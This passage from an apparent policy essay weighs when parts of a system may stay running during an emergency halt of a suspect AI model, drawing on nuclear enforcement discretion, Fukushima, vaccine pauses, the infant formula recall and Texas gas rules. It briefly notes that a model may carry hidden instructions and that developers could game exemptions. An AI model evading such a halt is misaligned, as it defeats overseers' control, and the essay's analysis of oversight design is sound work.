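The hospital faces a similar choice if switching to its fallback is dangerous. Suppose switching from the frontier model to manual triage causes 3 injuries in the confusion and 0.1 a day afterwards, while leaving the suspect model on causes 1.1 a day. If the investigation takes two days, leaving the model on causes 2.2 injuries and stopping it immediately causes 3.2. If the investigation takes four days, stopping immediately is better, with 3.4 injuries rather than 4.4. Over those four days, leaving the model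 on for two days and then stopping it is the worst option, with 5.4 injuries.

Mankamo and colleagues also warned against following such calculations mechanically. A rule that allowed more time when several systems had failed could tempt an operator to report a second failure just to keep the plant open. An AI developer could abuse a similar exemption by claiming that its fallback was broken.

Later work supported the general concern. Mankamo's *Technical Specification Action Requirements for AFW System Failures* examines another cooling system at four plants and describes substantial risk whether the plants kept running or shut down. NRC staff (2000) told the commissioners that the risk at low power and during shutdown could be significant. NRC's *Notice of Opportunity To Comment on Model Safety Evaluation* describes the agency's later work on risk-based rules for which shutdown state a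 plant must reach. None of this work provides values for an AI system. Reactor engineers had long records of pump failures and power cuts, while hospitals have almost no experience of losing a triage model for days.

### Japan's reactors after Fukushima

The Fukushima accident also led Japan to stop reactors that the tsunami had not damaged. Most shut down for routine inspections and stayed off while officials reviewed their safety and sought local consent; no single order closed them all. By May 2012 every reactor was off. Two ran again from that July until September 2013, after which Japan had no nuclear power for nearly two years.

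Utilities replaced the lost electricity by burning more imported fossil fuel, which raised prices. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimated how many people died because they used less heating. Prices rose more in some cities than in others because regional utilities had relied on nuclear power to different degrees. The paper compared how electricity use and deaths changed with prices and temperature.

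They found that higher prices led people to use less electricity, which increased deaths in very cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities, home to about 28% of Japan's population. If the effect was the same elsewhere, the national total would be about 4,600. That is a big assumption, because rural homes may use different fuels and have older residents.

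In a research brief, Neidell and colleagues compared this toll with a projected 130 deaths from radiation and an estimated 1,232 from the evacuation. They argued that the halt had probably contributed to more deaths than the accident. The abstract of the journal version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021), includes the finding about cold weather but not this comparison.

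The comparison doesn't show whether the halt was a mistake, because stopping other reactors could not save anyone who died in the evacuation after the first accident. The halt should be judged by how many deaths it prevented by avoiding another accident. If a second accident would also have killed 1,362 people, the halt would have had to prevent more than three such accidents in four years to outweigh 4,600 deaths. If a worse accident could have killed 100,000, removing a 4.6% chance of one would have been enough to offset those deaths. Nobody can observe that chance directly, and in 2011 officials had good reason to doubt their earlier estimates.

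The economists Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka give a different account of how the shortage killed people. They found that official campaigns to save electricity increased deaths, especially on very hot days, because people used less air conditioning. Prices rose in the same years as the campaigns, so their effects are hard to separate. Both studies still suggest that an energy shortage can kill people who would never appear in an accident report. Neither total is complete, because burning more fossil fuel also pollutes the air.

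The undamaged reactors could run without Fukushima Daiichi, but they had the same regulator and many stood on coasts exposed to tsunamis, so officials could not assume that they did not share the plant's weaknesses. The deaths are a reason to review reactors quickly and restart each one when it passes, but only a weak reason to have exempted all of them from the start. The government could also have reduced S without restarting any reactors by helping poorer households pay for heating.

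### The AstraZeneca vaccine pauses

In March 2021, several European countries paused use of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine after reports of unusual blood clots. France, Germany and Italy did so on 15 March. Three days later, the European Medicines Agency concluded that the vaccine's benefits still outweighed its risks, and all three countries soon resumed. By early April, the agency had reviewed 86 cases of clotting, 18 of them fatal, among about 25 million people who had received the vaccine in Europe.

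In *Interrupting vaccination policies can greatly spread SARS-CoV-2 and enhance mortality from COVID-19*, Faranda, Alberti and colleagues (2021) used a random simulation of the epidemic to compare deaths from the pause in vaccination with deaths from clots. In France and Italy, the extra COVID-19 deaths far exceeded the deaths from clots, even under pessimistic assumptions about the vaccine. They described their results as rough order-of-magnitude estimates.

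Although the study is about whole populations, its evidence is more like the reactor models than the Japanese death records. Faranda and colleagues estimated deaths from the pause with a model rather than counting them, and their result depends on how fast the virus was spreading and how soon people received the doses they had missed. A pause of a few days would do much less harm if clinics caught up within a week than if thousands of people cancelled their appointments for good. Polls that month showed falling confidence in the vaccine in several countries, but the reports of clots could have caused this even without a pause.

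The simulation also doesn't show differences between people. Researchers at Cambridge's Winton Centre compared serious clots with the intensive-care admissions that the vaccine would prevent over 16 weeks when infection rates were low. They estimated 1.1 clots and 0.8 prevented admissions per 100,000 people in their twenties, and 0.2 clots and 14.1 prevented admissions per 100,000 people in their sixties. At that level of infection, the vaccine offered older people a large net benefit but might do young people more harm than good.

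Several countries therefore resumed vaccination with age limits. France restricted the vaccine to people aged 55 and over, and Germany later recommended it mainly for those aged 60 and over. Denmark stopped using it altogether in April. S was lower there because infections were under control and other vaccines were available.

The pauses also gave doctors time to learn about the clots, including that heparin, a standard treatment for other clots, might make these worse. A simulation that counts only infections and side effects omits the value of this knowledge. People investigating an AI model might likewise learn during a short halt how to detect hidden instructions, which would make the model safer when it returned to use.

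### Which cases support an exemption

Accident inquiries give a biased picture of the effects of halts. Suppose officials order 1,000 halts, of which 10 cause a fatal accident and 40 prevent one. The 10 accidents lead to public inquiries, but in most of the 40 cases nobody can tell that an accident would have happened. Someone who read only the inquiries would think that halts were dangerous, even though they prevented four times as many accidents as they caused. Inquiries do sometimes record failures to halt, as when the platforms connected to Piper Alpha kept pumping oil.

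The cases also differ in what would have reduced the harm.

| Case | What would probably have helped | Support for an exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Lac-Mégantic | Starting another engine before leaving the train | None for the burning engine |
| Fukushima Unit 1 | Valves that did not close just because a sensor lost power | Some, for cooling when there is no sign of a leak |
| Texas | Cutting power to other customers instead of gas facilities | Strong, for the gas facilities |
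| San Francisco | Pulling over earlier and having more staff to answer requests | None |
| Grand Gulf model | Testing the remaining pumps and deciding within a day | Moderate, for short repairs |
| Japan's other reactors | Faster reviews and help with heating bills | Moderate, once a reactor had passed its review |
| AstraZeneca vaccine | Age limits | Strong, for older people where the virus was spreading |

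None of these cases clearly involves an independent part that officials should have left on. Colonial Pipeline may come closer, but the company could not know during the attack that its controls were safe. At Lac-Mégantic and in San Francisco, the trouble came from a dependency that few people had noticed. An exemption for independent parts would not have helped in either case, and might have encouraged people to trust a separation that did not exist.

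Officials could exempt some Texas electricity customers and older Europeans and still achieve the purpose of each halt. Utilities could save the grid by cutting off other customers, and vaccinating a 65-year-old did not expose a 25-year-old to clots. Exempting the hospital's dose check could also leave the purpose of the halt intact if the check had no channel to the frontier model.

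## Who should grant exemptions, and whether they stay narrow

Someone has to decide, before or during an emergency, that the dose check may stay on. A standing exemption is written into the rule in advance by lawmakers or regulators, like an airline's minimum equipment list. Case-by-case relief is a regulator's permission to keep a part running for one event. The US government gave this kind of relief in June 2026, when it let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026) describes two weeks of intensive negotiations before that decision.

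### Relief for one reactor at a time

Shutting a reactor down because safety equipment has failed can be riskier than running it during a short repair, as in the Grand Gulf model. NRC's *Enforcement Manual, Appendix F, Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2023) describes how the agency can agree not to enforce the repair deadline in a plant's licence for a short time if a shutdown would bring no safety benefit. The plant still violates its licence, and the agency can still penalise the operator for whatever caused the problem.

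The operator must show that the problem is temporary, that the operator could not reasonably have avoided it, and that there is no time to amend the licence. It must also explain the likely cause, consider whether other equipment has the same fault, and describe how it will offset the added risk. NRC staff make their own risk assessment. An operator that wants more than 72 hours must explain why a licence amendment would take longer, and requests for more than five days should be rare. An operator that can't make its case before the deadline must start shutting down while it keeps trying. The NRC can also end the relief early for any reason.

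The agency measures the added risk as

added risk = (f₁ − f₀) × t

where f₁ is the yearly frequency of core damage with the equipment broken, f₀ is the frequency without the fault, and t is the length of the relief in years. The guideline is at most 5 in 10 million. A separate guideline for a large, early release of radioactivity is ten times stricter. Staff may depart from both figures if they have good reasons.

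The Hope Creek plant in New Jersey asked for this relief on 31 January 2025. One of its four emergency diesel generators, generator A, was already out of service for planned maintenance when the operator, PSEG, found at 7:35 am that generator D was unfit for use. The licence gave PSEG two hours to restore one of the two and another 12 to shut the reactor down, so the deadline was 9:35 pm. According to NRC's *Notice of Enforcement Discretion for Hope Creek Generating Station* (2025), the agency heard of the problem at about noon, held a telephone conference at 8:30 pm and approved 28 more hours at 9:15 pm. PSEG had begun reducing power an hour before the approval in case the request was refused. Generator A was ready for use six minutes after the approval, so the plant did not need the extra time.

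PSEG calculated an added core-damage risk of 3.0 in 10 million for the 28 hours. At that rate, the plant would have reached the guideline after about 47 hours. The added risk of a large release was 3.7 in 100 million, which was closer to its limit of 5 in 100 million and would have reached it after about 38 hours. The risk guideline therefore works as a time limit that is shorter for more dangerous faults.

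PSEG told the agency that it could not have avoided the situation because nobody had anticipated generator D's failure, but a later inspection report, NRC's *Hope Creek Generating Station* (2025), describes earlier signs of trouble. On 23 January, a test of generator D had shown too much pressure across its oil filter, a possible sign of water in the oil. Three days later, operators drained about half a litre of water from one of its oil tanks. PSEG still took generator A out of service that night. An engineer then asked for an oil sample from generator D's crankcase, but nobody took it. When the laboratory results from the 23 January test arrived, they showed 36 times as much water as PSEG's limit allowed.

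The agency's decision may have been right, because the added risk was small and generator A was nearly ready. But one of the conditions for relief was apparently not met, and officials who had to decide within an hour of the call had little chance of discovering that. The NRC found out because it inspects plants after granting relief. In September 2025, it issued a notice of violation and rated the failure as having low to moderate safety significance. By then, PSEG had put generator D back into service without confirming the cause, found water in its oil again ten days later, and repaired it in March.

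Operators don't often get this relief. The NRC's *NOEDs Issued to Power Reactor Licensees* lists 16 notices from 2020 to 2025. It marks only two requests as denied since 2000, but that doesn't show that the agency is too generous. A list of issued notices may leave out some refusals, and informal talks with staff probably discourage weak requests.

In severe weather, the NRC can also weigh harm outside the plant, such as the effect on public health of losing its electricity. A government body or an independent body such as a regional power authority, not just the operator, must have judged the situation an emergency, and the operator has to give the NRC the name and telephone number of the official who did so. An AI regulator could similarly require a health authority to confirm a developer's claim that a halt would harm hospitals.

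### Delayed stops in British workplaces

Section 22 of Britain's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* lets an inspector prohibit an activity that risks serious personal injury. The prohibition can take effect immediately or after a set period. *Types of notice*, guidance from the Health and Safety Executive, tells inspectors to delay it only if stopping at once would be more dangerous than stopping later. For example, it might be dangerous to interrupt an industrial process partway through a cycle.

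A deferred notice gives the operator time to stop in an orderly way, but the activity must still stop. HSE's *Drafting notices* advises inspectors to discuss the date with the operator first, which makes sense because the operator knows how long a safe shutdown takes. If the operator appeals, the prohibition stays in force unless an employment tribunal suspends it. The operator bears the burden of proof in the appeal.

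The hospital could use a short deferral for the move to manual triage. In the earlier invented example, confusion during that move caused 3 injuries, and leaving the suspect model on caused 1.1 a day. Suppose that moving one ward at a time over four hours cuts the 3 injuries to 1. Running the model for those four hours causes about 0.2 injuries (1.1 × 4 ÷ 24), so the deferral prevents about 1.8 injuries overall. A deferral of more than about 1.8 days would do more harm than good, because the model would cause more than the 2 injuries that the slower move prevents.

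Deferring a halt, like using a machine's controlled stop, is a poor choice during an attack. It also works only if the official knows roughly how long the changeover will take. A hospital can give an estimate if it has practised the changeover, but otherwise it is likely to ask for too much time.

### Specialised infant formula from a closed factory

In February 2022, Abbott recalled powdered infant formula made at its factory in Sturgis, Michigan, and stopped production there. Four babies who had consumed the factory's products had fallen ill with bacterial infections, and two had died. Inspectors found *Cronobacter*, a bacterium that can kill young babies, in the factory, but genetic tests did not match it to the available patient samples.

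Some people depended on specialised products from Sturgis, such as children with certain metabolic disorders who can't safely digest ordinary formula. The FDA was concerned that going without these products could worsen their conditions and in some cases endanger their lives, according to Food Safety News' *FDA clears release of limited infant formula on a case-by-case basis*. On 29 April, ten weeks after the recall, Abbott (2022) announced that it would release limited quantities of metabolic formulas free of charge at the agency's request. The formulas came from batches that Abbott had been holding back but hadn't recalled, and patients obtained them through health professionals according to need.

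The FDA allowed the release of these batches without claiming that they were free of the fault. They came from the same factory, and the agency acknowledged that Abbott's standard tests had covered only a limited number of samples, according to a notice reproduced in *FDA to allow Abbott to release product to individuals*. More thorough testing would have taken time that some patients didn't have. In the terms used earlier, q was uncertain but S was very high for these patients, so the exemption rested on need rather than independence. These batches would have been a bad choice for a baby who could drink another brand.

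Releasing another product, EleCare, required a judge's approval because a court-approved agreement between Abbott and the government now governed the factory. In May, the court amended the agreement to let Abbott release limited quantities (Abbott, 2022). If a court orders an AI halt, an exemption could likewise have to wait for a hearing, even when both the regulator and the developer support it.

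By the second half of June, the releases had supplied 2,958 people, according to FDA's *Information Regarding Medically Necessary Specialty Infant Formulas*. About 500,000 containers were still available, roughly 170 for each person already supplied, so a lack of stock was clearly not the reason the exemption stayed narrow. Each patient or hospital had to contact Abbott, which kept out people who could use something else but may also have left out families who did not know to ask.

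Meanwhile, the wider shortage got much worse. Abbott made about 40% of the infant formula sold in the United States, and other brands could not replace it quickly. Datasembly, which tracks retail stock, reported that 43% of formula products were out of stock in early May and more than 70% by the end of the month. Other trackers gave much lower figures. In mid-May, the government eased import rules and began flying in formula from abroad. The factory restarted on 4 June, closed again after a storm flooded parts of it on 13 June, and resumed production in July.

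Deciding one case at a time can hide this kind of harm. Any one family could switch brands, so S looked small for each, but the other brands ran out when millions of families tried to switch at once. An AI regulator could likewise refuse relief to many hospitals because each could move to a rival developer's model, even though the rival didn't have enough computing capacity for all of them. Someone has to be given the task of adding up the cases, because a process built around individual requests doesn't assign it to anyone.

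### The Texas gas register

After the February 2021 blackouts, Texas lawmakers required a register of gas facilities that utilities should try to spare from power cuts. They assigned the rules to the Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates the state's oil and gas industry. Registered facilities also had to prepare for extreme weather. *Texas Establishes First of Its Kind Designation of Natural Gas Facilities* reports that more than 19,000 gas production facilities are subject to this duty.

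The first draft of the rule let a company apply for an exception by paying $150 and stating that its facility was not prepared to operate in a weather emergency. A company could therefore have cited its lack of preparation as grounds for an exception from preparing. Legislators and the press objected. According to the Railroad Commission of Texas, its chairman, Wayne Christian, replied that the $150 was "just an application fee" and that staff could reject applications.

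The commission adopted a stricter final rule on 30 November 2021. Companies had to provide objective evidence for an exception. Underground gas storage, pipelines that directly serve power plants and some other highly critical facilities could not apply, according to TIPRO, an association of Texas oil and gas producers. By June 2022, the Railroad Commission of Texas's *Instructions Form CI-X, Critical Designation Exception Application* (2022) limited applications to a few types of facility, such as gas wells that produced between 15,000 and 250,000 cubic feet a day.

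The commission changed the list again that November. *Texas RRC Amends Rule on Critical Designation of Natural Gas Infrastructure* (2022), a note to clients from the law firm Baker Botts, says one aim was to focus on facilities that were truly critical. A shorter list also shortens power cuts for everyone else. A bill introduced in the Texas Legislature in 2025 proposed letting owners apply for critical status for particular seasons only.

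Attaching duties to an exemption discourages companies from exaggerating their importance to get one, but it can also deter operators whose components should be exempt. In Texas, the early worry was that companies would try to get off the list of exemptions because protection came with expensive duties. Similarly, a hospital might leave its dose check off a register to save the cost of a yearly drill, and patients would bear the consequences. Regulators may therefore need to make registration compulsory for a few components, as Texas did for gas storage.

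*RRC's February 2022 Energy News* (Railroad Commission of Texas, 2022) says the commission promised to check the evidence in applications for exceptions. Those checks would catch companies that left the register without good reason. A useful audit would also compare the register with the utilities' own lists of protected circuits, because registration doesn't protect a gas facility if the utility has never marked the circuit that supplies it.

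### Exceptions during a government shutdown

When Congress fails to fund parts of the US government, the Antideficiency Act requires much of their work to stop. The act has a standing exemption for emergencies involving human life or the protection of property. In 1990, Congress narrowed this exemption to exclude regular work whose suspension would not imminently threaten life or property.

In September 2019, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the Interior Department had broken the law during the 35-day government shutdown that began in December 2018. The department had used visitors' fees to pay for routine work in national parks, such as cleaning toilets and collecting rubbish, after the usual funds for that work ran out. It had stretched its authority over the fees rather than the emergency exception, but it still continued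 work that the law required it to stop.

The following month, GAO ruled on the Internal Revenue Service, which had kept processing tax returns and paying refunds. GAO accepted that staff could handle incoming tax payments because this protected government property, but it did not accept the same reasoning for refunds. The administration had argued that because Congress permanently provides the money for refunds, it must also have allowed staff to pay them. The government had taken the opposite view in earlier shutdowns.

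Both agencies had understandable reasons, since rubbish and human waste were piling up in the parks and many families were counting on their refunds. But the people who decided what was exempt also faced the public's anger if services stopped, which gave them a reason to read the rules generously. GAO's rulings came seven to nine months after the shutdown ended and could not undo the work. The White House budget office also maintained that GAO's opinions did not bind the executive branch.

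AI developers would have a similar reason to interpret an exemption broadly, and they would also lose revenue during a halt. If a rule exempted "safety-critical" components and let developers decide which components qualified, a developer could keep its triage model running for months before anyone ruled against it. The FAA's ban on vague entries in equipment lists would be a good model for writing AI exemptions.

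### Speed, expertise and pressure

A regulator that grants relief during an emergency can consider what has gone wrong. The NRC knew which two generators were out, what the weather forecast was and when the repair would finish. A list written a year earlier couldn't have included those details. Case-by-case relief also expires on its own, so old permissions don't accumulate.

It takes a lot of expert time, though. Thirteen NRC officials took part in the Hope Creek decision, including risk analysts, electrical and mechanical engineers, and an inspector based at the plant. They had a risk model of the plant and about nine hours' warning. An AI halt could affect hundreds of organisations in one evening. If 500 hospitals asked to keep a component on and a regulator's team needed an hour for each, the last hospital would wait nearly three weeks, even if the team worked day and night.

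The June 2026 order gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to comply, and the AI Kill Switch Act would allow up to a week to reconsider an order, which would stay in force in the meantime. Neither timetable would work for a dose check that pharmacists need that night. Under the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the hospital could not appeal.

An official with so little time will depend heavily on the developer's evidence. PSEG's request shows how an operator can leave out facts that count against it, whether or not it means to mislead. The problem is probably worse in AI, because an inspector can examine a diesel generator and its oil, while a model's training history exists mainly in the developer's records. Relief is also open to political pressure. A large company with direct access to a minister may get an answer first, and outsiders can't easily tell whether its case was the most urgent.

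A standing list of exemptions lets staff act without waiting to call anyone. Officials can also debate the exemptions at a calmer time, when they can test each claim and consult people who dispute it. But the pressure for exemptions then moves to the drafting of the list, where companies have more patience than the public. The $150 exception in Texas might have survived if nobody had noticed it before the final vote.

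A list of exempt components also becomes less accurate over time. Suppose that each year 20% of the components that still qualify change in a way that should end their approval, and nobody reports it. After five years without review, only about a third of the approvals would still be justified (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). An annual review that caught these changes would keep the share at or above 80%. The actual rate of change for AI components may well be higher than 20% a year.

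If a regulator keeps granting the same relief, it makes sense to write a general rule. The NRC sometimes does this for groups of plants. In July 2026, for example, Groom (2026) told the agency's regional offices when not to cite certain violations involving electrical circuit breakers and similar devices (*Enforcement Guidance Memorandum 2026-001*). Such a policy saves time, but officials no longer look at each plant's circumstances as closely as they did at Hope Creek.

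### Exemptions registered in advance

A hybrid would use a register for the first hours of a halt and case-by-case decisions after that. Operators would register a component before any emergency, with evidence that it is independent or that its powers are limited enough to make a fault tolerable. A registered component could stay on when a halt began, but its exemption would expire after a short period unless an official renewed it, and the official could cancel the exemption at any time. Any unregistered component would stop, and its operator could apply for an exemption while it was off.

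For the hospital's dose check, an entry might look like this. The periods are illustrative.

| Part of the entry | For the dose check |
|---|---|
| What may stay on | One named version, on its own server, giving warnings only |
| Evidence | Training history, a map of connections, and a drill with the frontier model off |
| Condition during a halt | Pharmacists recheck high-risk prescriptions by hand |
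| Expiry of the entry | After 12 months, or as soon as the model, its data feeds or its server changes |
| Expiry during a halt | After 72 hours, unless an official renews it |
| Cancellation | Immediate, by an official or the hospital's duty manager |

The yearly expiry date keeps approvals from becoming outdated. The 72-hour one reflects how little is known on the first night, when an official may not yet have asked whether the fault came from data that the dose check also used. If the official does nothing, the component stops, so an overworked regulator could switch off a useful dose check by neglect. A regulator that expected a long queue could reduce this risk by renewing exemptions for similar components as a group.

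Several bodies should contribute to the exemption decision. A technical agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation or the UK's AI Security Institute, is best placed to judge whether a component shares the fault. A health regulator knows more about what happens to patients when the dose check stops. The official who ordered the halt should be able to cancel an exemption but should not need to approve each one that night. The developer should supply evidence but have no vote. The hospital should be able to apply for an exemption even if the developer doesn't.

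It must be possible to cancel an exemption even when other systems have failed. If the order to switch off the dose check is sent over the hospital's network and the network is down, the check will keep running after its exemption has ended. A telephone call to a duty manager with access to a physical switch is slower but more dependable.

A register also creates a security problem, because anyone who could read it would know which components stay on during a halt and could attack those first. The regulator could publish which kinds of component qualify and how many each operator has registered, but keep server names and connection maps confidential. GAO could expose the agencies' overreach in 2019 because it had access to records that the public did not. An auditor of AI exemptions would also need access to non-public records, preferably while the halt was still in force.

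The main drawback of the hybrid is how much work the regulator must do before anything has gone wrong. If 5,000 hospitals each registered one component and each yearly review took two days, the regulator would need about 45 reviewers working 220 days a year. It could hire fewer by testing widely used products once and checking only how each hospital had installed them. But hospitals that buy the same product share its faults, so one mistaken approval could leave thousands of faulty dose checks running at the same time.
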